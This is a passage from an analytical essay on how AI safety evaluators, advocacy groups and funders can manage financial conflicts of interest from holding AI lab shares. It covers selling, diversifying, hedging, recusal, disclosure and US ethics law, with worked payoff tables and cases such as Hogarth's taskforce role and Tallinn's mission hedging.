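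A trading restriction stops an evaluator from trading on confidential information, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest and may make it worse. Anthropic's shares fell 24% from their first-day close to their low the following week. A restricted organization whose shares were worth $60 million at that first close would have lost $14.4 million without being able to sell, and would have had reason to hope that its own report didn't lower the price further.

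The restriction may also need to cover other companies. In 2024, a jury found an employee of the drug company Medivation liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar company after learning that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, but an evaluator with bad news about OpenAI should be cautious about trading Anthropic or Nvidia.

If an organization invests in the whole sector by owning each company's shares separately, having confidential information from four labs might force it to stop trading most of its portfolio. Trading policies often exempt broad index funds because a single company has little effect on their value. If a lab makes up 5% of a fund, a 10% fall in the lab's share price lowers the fund's value by 0.5%. The exemption makes less sense for a narrow AI fund in which one lab makes up a quarter of the value.

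### Limits on investors who back rivals

Labs have also worried about investors who know their secrets and own shares in competitors. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked investors not to fund five companies it considered close rivals, including Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). Futurism reported that a person with knowledge of the deal told the Financial Times that OpenAI offered investors a share of the round on the understanding that "you can't commit to our competitors". The Financial Times article, excerpted by Slashdot, explained that venture firms receive sensitive information about the companies they back, but that companies rarely insist on exclusivity. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since the request made it harder for its rivals to raise money.

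Sam Altman later described a narrower rule in sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

The stricter version would have forced a venture firm that wanted a stake in every leading lab to choose between OpenAI and the others. Under the narrower version, the firm could have invested in all of them but might have lost access to OpenAI's confidential information. Neither version would affect an index fund that buys publicly traded shares, because the fund receives no confidential information and makes no promises to the lab.

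Investors have become less exclusive as labs have needed more money. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported in February that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both OpenAI investors, were expected to join an Anthropic funding round of more than $20 billion. Microsoft also owns shares in both labs.

A lab could adapt the narrower rule for evaluators, but the test of whether an investment is passive would miss the main danger. An evaluator that was given Anthropic shares would be a passive investor, with no board seat or say in the company. OpenAI would still have good reason to hesitate before showing it an unreleased model, because the evaluator would be writing a public report about OpenAI and would profit if Anthropic did better.

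## Choosing between selling, spreading, standing aside and disclosing

An organization that owns shares in lab A and wants people to trust its ratings could replace those shares with a fund that holds the whole AI sector. For the $60 million endowment in the earlier example, the gain from a rating biased toward A would fall from $1.2 million to zero. The loss from a rule that lowers every company's value by 5% would stay at $3 million, but the loss from the uneven rule, which mostly spares A, would rise from $0.6 million to $3 million.

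Spreading the money therefore removes favoritism, but it can strengthen an organization's resistance to regulation. The table compares spreading with the organization's other options. The comparison assumes that AI companies make up 30% of the broad stock fund, in the sector's usual proportions, and that the fund's other companies are unaffected.

| What happens to the $60 million in A | Rating: A +2%, B −2% | Even rule: all −5% | Uneven rule: A −1%, B and C −8%, suppliers −4% |
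|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in A | +$1.2M | −$3.0M | −$0.6M |
| Half moves to the AI sector | +$0.6M | −$3.0M | −$1.8M |
| All moves to the AI sector | $0 | −$3.0M | −$3.0M |
| All moves to a broad stock fund | $0 | −$0.9M | −$0.9M |
| Half moves to government bonds | +$0.6M | −$1.5M | −$0.3M |
| All moves to government bonds | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stays in A, with a $60 million bet against the AI sector | +$1.2M | $0 | +$2.4M |

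Every figure falls to zero only if the organization holds no AI shares. A broad stock fund comes fairly close and still earns a return from shares, so it is a sensible choice for an organization that doesn't want to hold only bonds. An AI fund suits an organization that compares labs and takes no position on laws. For an organization that campaigns on AI laws, moving from A to an AI fund makes the pull on its judgment stronger, or at best leaves it the same.

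### Selling on a fixed schedule

Selling everything at once removes the conflict of interest fastest, but a board that worries about picking a bad day can instead sell a twelfth of the shares every month for a year. If the price held steady, the $60 million in A would fall to $30 million after six months, and the gain from the biased rating to $600,000. A fixed schedule also stops managers from selling just before a critical report or waiting until after a favorable one.

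Selling the stake on a schedule leaves the incentive in place until the final sale, and the plan fails if the board can suspend it. The board is most tempted to do so when the price is rising, which is also when the stake is becoming a bigger problem. Publishing the schedule in advance makes suspending it embarrassing for the board.

Selling early can be expensive. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had invested $500 million in Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that the stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went toward repaying customers. That was a 77% gain, but Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between January and November 2026. A charity that sold $60 million of Anthropic shares in January would have missed a gain of well over $100 million.

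This is a real cost, though it looks larger in hindsight than it was. The price in 2024 already reflected what buyers expected of Anthropic, and the shares could have collapsed. A charity that sells at a fair price gives up the chance of an unusual gain but also avoids the risk of an unusual loss. The argument for waiting is stronger if the charity's staff understand AI better than other investors do. But an organization that keeps shares because it expects the lab to do well also has a financial reason to want that outcome.

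### Hedging without selling

A hedge is a second investment that gains when the first one loses. An organization with $60 million in A could borrow another $60 million of A's shares and sell them, promising to buy them back later. If A's price fell, the organization's profit on the borrowed shares would equal the loss on its own. Every payoff in the table would be zero while the hedge lasted.

The table's last row shows that hedging with the wrong investment does harm. If the organization bets against the whole AI sector instead of against A, the shared change cancels out but A's own change remains. The organization no longer loses money from the even rule, but it makes $2.4 million from the uneven one, because its bet against the sector gains $3 million while its shares in A lose only $0.6 million. A hedge meant to reduce the conflict would have given the organization a direct financial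 reason to campaign for a law that hurts A's rivals.

Even a correct hedge can leave an organization short of cash. Suppose an organization had borrowed and sold $60 million of Anthropic stock at the November low of $73.85. By the close on December 3, that short position would have lost about $38 million. The organization's own shares would have gained as much, but it would have needed cash to cover the loss, and during a lockup it couldn't have raised that cash by selling the shares. Lockup agreements usually forbid hedging as well. And unless the organization ends the hedge on the day it sells its shares, it will profit from A's failures.

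### Shares that an organization cannot sell yet

A lockup delays sales for months. An unlisted company's shares may have no buyer, or the company may have to approve the sale. Donors can attach conditions too. An organization should also check which class of stock it is getting. For example, Anthropic matches employees' gifts with its Class N common stock, according to Pollard, and a recipient needs to know when and how it could sell those shares.

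The problem is easiest to solve before the gift arrives. If the shares are in a donor-advised fund, the organization can ask the fund's provider to sell them first and send cash. It can also refuse a gift that requires it to keep the shares.

An organization that already owns shares it can't sell could promise to give away any further gain. Suppose it has 500,000 shares at $120 each and pledges everything above that price to a food bank. A rating that raised the price by 2% would then earn the organization nothing, but a critical report that lowered the price by 2% would still cost it $1.2 million. The organization would no longer have a financial reason to flatter the lab, though it would still have one to protect it. Removing both reasons requires someone else to take the losses as well as the gains.

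Until it can sell, the organization can follow a few interim rules:

- Write down now that the shares will go on sale on the first permitted day, and in what amounts.
- Leave the shares out of the budget, so that no salary depends on their price.
- Ask outsiders to grade the lab and its closest rivals, or postpone that rating.
- State the number of shares in every publication about AI companies.

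An organization can't sell a gift it hasn't received, so expected stakes need a different safeguard. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the animal research funder Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. For an AI safety organization, limiting each funder isn't enough if many of them work at the same lab. A better limit would cover all donors with most of their wealth in one lab, for example by capping their combined gifts at a tenth of the budget. The organization would have to ask donors what they own, and some would rather not answer.

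### How US law treats officials who own shares

For decades, the US government has regulated which investments its officials may keep while working on matters that affect those investments. The central law, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*), makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take a personal and substantial part in a particular matter if they know that they have a financial interest in it. An official's financial interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, an organization where the official is a director or employee, and a prospective employer with whom the official is negotiating. Congress last amended the section in December 2022, changing only references to other laws.

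The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) distinguishes between two kinds of matter. A matter involving specific parties is something like a contract, an investigation or a lawsuit. A matter of general applicability affects an identifiable class, such as all frontier labs, without naming anyone. A safety rating resembles the first kind, and a proposed law on audits resembles the second.

The Code of Federal Regulations exempts some interests because they are too small or remote to affect an official's work. *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* sets the limits, and what the official's spouse and minor children own counts toward them.

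| What the official owns | Matter involving specific parties | Matter of general applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares in a party to the matter | $15,000 across all parties | Not applicable |
| Listed shares in other affected companies, such as rivals | $25,000, counting shares in the parties | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected sector | $50,000 | $50,000 |
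| Diversified funds | No limit | No limit |
| Unlisted shares | No exemption | No exemption |

An official above the limit must stand aside, sell the excess or obtain a waiver. A rising price can push someone over the limit. A holding of 150 Anthropic shares was worth about $14,600 at the close on the first day of trading and about $18,150 two weeks later. The regulations suggest a standing order with a broker to sell when the value passes $15,000. Before Anthropic listed, an official with even one share couldn't have used these exemptions.

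The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit for shares in a party from $5,000 to $15,000 and added the exemptions for sector funds and for companies that aren't parties. It isn't always obvious which limit applies to a fund. In 2024 the office issued advice on whether "thematic" funds count as sector funds or diversified ones, a question that would also arise for an AI fund.

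An AI safety organization could copy several features of this system. It separates single companies, sectors and the whole market, as the payoff formula does. It also counts shares in a rival, which Apollo's recusal rule doesn't. In one of its examples, a member of a drug advisory panel owns $20,000 of stock in a company whose only competitor is seeking approval, and may take part only because the holding is under $25,000. The law's rule on job negotiations would also cover a safety researcher who was discussing a post at a lab, but not one who merely hoped for an offer.

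The sector-fund limit fits less well. At the $50,000 limit, the even rule would cost an official $2,500, while an official with $15,000 in A would gain only $300 from the biased rating. The higher limit makes sense if one official usually has less influence over a general rule than over a contract or an investigation. A group that exists to influence general rules can't rely on that reasoning, so it should treat an AI fund more strictly than the US government does. The dollar limits are meant for households, so a $60 million endowment would need different ones. The group could set them by capping how much it could gain or lose from a single decision. If its budget were $10 million, it capped the effect of any rating at 0.5% of that budget, or $50,000, and a rating could change A's value by 2%, it could own up to $2.5 million of A.

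An exemption also covers officials who work for a charity or serve as unpaid directors of one. They may work on a matter that affects the charity's shares in a listed company if they play no role in choosing the charity's investments, the matter doesn't affect the charity in any other way, and the charity has no relationship with the company beyond investing and routine purchases. An AI safety organization could use these conditions to test whether its staff are independent enough of its endowment. Many evaluators would fail because they depend on the labs for access, free computing or contracts.

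Written rules also need someone to enforce them. *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (Dylus-Yukins and Payne, 2026) analyzed answers from more than 140 federal offices and agencies about their ethics programs in 2025. It found less compliance than before and a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations. No prosecutor enforces a nonprofit's internal policy, so its board has to be willing to discipline a colleague or turn down a donor.

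### Ian Hogarth's shares in AI companies

The British government faced a similar problem when it chose an investor to lead its AI safety work. In June 2023 it appointed Ian Hogarth, a founder of the venture capital firm Plural, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. Labs had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

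Four of Ian Hogarth's investments fell within the taskforce's scope. They were in the model developers Anthropic and Stability AI and in Conjecture and Lakera, which work on AI safety and security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company outside the taskforce's scope.

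The most useful part of the agreement was that it fixed the sale price of Hogarth's shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair. Nothing he did in the job could then change what he received, so r in the payoff formula was zero from his first day, even though he still had to find buyers for unlisted shares. The agreement would also have protected him from a loss if the price had fallen after June 2023, so it removed his reasons to flatter Anthropic or protect it. He probably gave up a large profit, but the register doesn't name the buyers, so a reader can't tell who received it.

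Besides covering his own shares, the agreement required him to stand aside from government purchases involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and barred him from passing confidential information to his outside businesses. He remained a partner at Plural but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. Funds in which he was only a passive minority investor were exempt.

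These measures dealt well with favoritism toward one lab. It is harder to tell how well they dealt with the sector incentive, because the department let him keep interests it considered out of scope and didn't list them all. If those interests included a fund invested heavily in chipmakers, he would have had a financial reason to worry about strict AI rules. Plural's investments in startups that use AI could have given him a similar reason.

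### When standing aside is not enough

Recusal works best for a narrow personal interest. If one of an organization's ten researchers owns Anthropic shares, the other nine can grade Anthropic and its rivals. The researcher still gains or loses money on the shares but has less influence over the grades. Recusal doesn't work when the organization owns the shares, because all its staff depend on the same endowment.

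Standing aside also fails when the conflict covers too much of someone's job. Matt Clifford had chaired Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, since it began in 2022. In 2026 he took a job managing Anthropic's international affairs and planned to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. The government had decided that recusal would be enough. Within days Clifford announced he would step down, saying he didn't want his new role to become a distraction. He agreed to stay until November 6, with safeguards, while ministers looked for a replacement.

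The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that nobody had accused Clifford of impropriety, and that both ARIA and Anthropic said the barrier between his roles had held. Anthropic was also one of ARIA's suppliers. A chair can leave the room when the board discusses one supplier, but standing aside from an agency's whole approach to AI is much harder. In a letter, the UK Parliament science committee asked whether any conflict would be too significant to manage through recusal. An organization should answer that question before it has a particular person in mind. One possible rule is that anyone who would have to stand aside from more than a few important decisions a year must sell the shares or change jobs.

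*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes keeping risk evaluators from acquiring a financial interest in the first place. It points out that nearly all AI company staff, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares, so they could lose huge sums by raising the alarm. Paying evaluators in cash would remove that incentive to stay quiet. An outside safety organization could likewise prevent the conflict by requiring anyone it hires from a lab to sell their shares before starting.

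One Anthropic employee with equity has replied that colleagues and friends distort people's judgment far more than shares do. That may well be true, but it is an argument for dealing with both. Under the proposal, labs might pay safety staff less in total than other researchers, which would push talented people into other work, so the cash would have to fully replace the shares. The same employee also said that giving up his shares would barely change his charitable motives, because his colleagues' much larger holdings would fund the causes he cares about anyway.

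### Moskovitz and Tuna's gift of their Anthropic stake

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit illustrates that point on a much larger scale. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article in which Moskovitz said the couple had invested to promote safety. The Times described him as worried that AI was advancing too quickly for society to control. He had served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

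Transferring shares to a nonprofit stops the donors from profiting personally from them, but it doesn't end their charitable interest in the company's success and may even increase it. Suppose a couple owns $60 million of shares in company A and plans to give away 90% of them. A 2% rise in the share price is worth $120,000 to the couple and $1.08 million to charities. If they transfer all the shares to a nonprofit, the same rise is worth nothing to them and $1.2 million to charities. Someone who cares more about the causes than about being richer would want A to succeed at least as much as before.

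The spokesperson's account suggests that the couple gave away the whole stake, but Longterm Wiki's rough figures imply that they may still own most of it, unless the $500 million the wiki mentions is an older valuation of everything they had.

If the nonprofit sells its Anthropic shares and buys bonds, it no longer has a stake in Anthropic's share price. If it buys an AI fund instead, it still has a reason to protect the sector, but no longer has one to favor Anthropic. If it keeps the shares, its future grantees have an indirect stake in Anthropic.

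The nonprofit could also keep the shares and promise to spend the money only on causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention. AI safety groups would then have no direct stake in the share price, but they could still benefit from a higher price, because Anthropic shares that pay for malaria nets can free other money in a funder's budget for AI safety. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the global health grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion and said it expected considerably more funding for such work in future. Pollard also quoted its chief executive, Alexander Berger, saying that Coefficient might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster. Some of its grantees may therefore already be benefiting from expectations about AI wealth, even if none of their money comes from selling Anthropic shares.

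The couple's transfer is still better than doing nothing, because personal profit is a separate motive and they have given up at least some of that profit. Its main weakness is secrecy, because outsiders can't find out whether the nonprofit still owns the shares.

### A firewall between donors and grantmakers

In the 2025 forum discussion, Jason suggested a firewall between grantmaking and donors who hold shares in a lab. The donors would put money into a fund, and a separate committee would choose the grants without consulting them or showing them draft decisions. Grantees wouldn't need to know or please the donors.

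A firewall like this would reduce the pressure on individual grants. If the donor can't cancel a grant over a critical report, then until the donor decides whether to refill the fund, the grantee risks little funding by publishing one. Paying several years' funding in advance would help for the same reason, and paying it in cash would protect the grantee from a fall in the lab's share price.

The fund's size would still depend on the value of the shares until it sold them. The committee would also know where its money came from and might avoid grants that could upset the donors. Donors who can replace the committee can choose members who already agree with them, so they don't need to interfere with any particular grant. Fixed terms would make that harder, as would letting the committee appoint its own successors. The most convincing evidence that a firewall works would be a grant to a group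 that campaigns against the donors' own lab, followed by another contribution from the same donors.

### Jaan Tallinn's policy of investing in AI

Jaan Tallinn has a reason not to sell his AI investments, one that philanthropists call mission hedging. He has described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving matters more if AI advances quickly. AI shares should rise in that case, so he would have the most money when safety work needed it most.

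Critics object that an investment helps the company and looks like an endorsement. Tallinn has said that the appearance of approval gave him pause, but that Anthropic could have raised the same money elsewhere. If he is right, that answers the objection about money but not the one about approval. His reply also applies only to money paid to the company, since someone who buys listed shares from another investor gives the company nothing directly.

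The hedging argument is stronger for owning the whole sector than for owning one lab. To use invented figures, suppose an investor has $60 million and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If it advances slowly, AI shares lose half their value. If it advances quickly, one of three equally promising labs becomes worth six times as much and the other two 1.5 times as much.

| Outcome | Chance | $60 million in lab A | $60 million across the three labs |
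|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances slowly | 1 in 2 | $30M | $30M |
| AI advances quickly and A wins | 1 in 6 | $360M | $180M |
| AI advances quickly and another lab wins | 1 in 3 | $90M | $180M |

When AI advances quickly, both investors have $180 million on average, but the investor who chose A has a two in three chance of having only $90 million when the need is greatest. That matters if the best projects get money first, so that later grants do less good than earlier ones. If the good from grants grew with the square root of the money, holding only A would do as much good as having a certain $160 million, compared with $180 million for owning all three labs.

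Adding chipmakers might improve the hedge further. Their sales depend more on how much the whole industry spends on computing than on which lab is ahead. Chip shares fell after Amodei's September essay, which is some evidence that their prices closely follow the expected pace of AI.

A stake in a single lab can make sense as a hedge if the danger comes mainly from that lab. An investor hedging this way would own the lab they trust least, so that they have the most money when it is winning. People who invested in Anthropic because they considered it the most careful lab did the opposite, since their wealth grows most when the developer they trust succeeds. Hedging therefore doesn't justify their investment, though they may have had other good reasons, such as influence over a young company or a belief that its shares were cheap.

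The hedge also has to produce cash in time, so unlisted or locked shares are a poor hedge over the next six months. Tallinn has acknowledged that a lack of readily spendable money limited his grants, even though his total wealth could have covered larger ones. Mission hedging protects a donor against rapid progress, but it may not protect against a catastrophe, because if an AI disaster caused share prices to crash, the money would disappear just as demand for safety work rose.

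Even a perfect mission hedge preserves the sector incentive, because it works by making the investor richer when AI advances faster. Tallinn's call for a halt to AI training suggests that this incentive doesn't control his public views, but it could still affect someone less committed. A grantmaker can reasonably hold AI shares as a hedge if it leaves judgments about laws and pauses to organizations with no claim on those shares. An advocacy group that hedges this way will always have to explain why it would profit if its campaign failed.

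### What disclosure can do

Disclosure doesn't change anyone's payoff. A rater who reports owning $60 million of A still gains $1.2 million from the biased rating. Moore and colleagues found that people can be biased without knowing it, so a rater who honestly discloses a stake may still write a slanted report and believe it.

Disclosure lets readers run the checks for themselves if it contains enough detail. Hogarth's register named the companies whose shares he had to sell and explained how the sales worked. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that Ashman, the managing partner of a British government AI body, is recused from decisions that might conflict with her personal or financial interests. But it doesn't list those interests, so readers can't check whether the recusal is adequate.

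Telling people about a conflict of interest before advising them is also more useful than posting a note on a website. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Before he joined Anthropic, he said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning this if he wasn't sure the other person knew.

A good disclosure names each lab and gives the number of shares, since their value can change by half in two weeks. It states what fraction of the budget comes from people with large stakes in a lab, when the organization plans to sell, and who stood aside from which decisions. It should also report exceptions. Under section 208, the public can request copies of most waivers that let an official work despite a conflict. A nonprofit could publish its own waivers without waiting for a request.

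### Matching the safeguard to the decision

The table is a starting point for an organization deciding what to do. "Stake through donors" covers both existing funders with shares in one lab and gifts the organization expects. Disclosure is appropriate in every case, so the table lists it only where it is probably enough by itself.

| Decision | Single-lab stake | AI sector fund | Broad stock fund | Stake through donors |
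|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating labs against each other | Sell or spread; until then, let outsiders grade the lab and its rivals | Check that the fund's proportions match the sector's | Disclose | Limit the budget share from any one lab's shareholders |
| Testing a lab's unreleased model | Sell before talks begin, or decline work on that lab and its rivals | Check the trading rules first | Disclose | Seek several years' funding in advance, in cash |
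| Campaigning on a law that costs some labs more | Sell; spreading can increase the loss from the law | Move to a broad fund or bonds | Disclose the AI portion | Publish the position before accepting the gift |
| Campaigning on a pause or a rule for every lab | Sell; spreading leaves the sector incentive | Move to a broad fund or bonds | Disclose the AI portion | Publish the position before accepting the gift |
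| Making grants for AI safety | Sell on a fixed schedule and use a firewall | Reasonable as a hedge if others judge policy | Disclose | Use a committee that the donors cannot replace |
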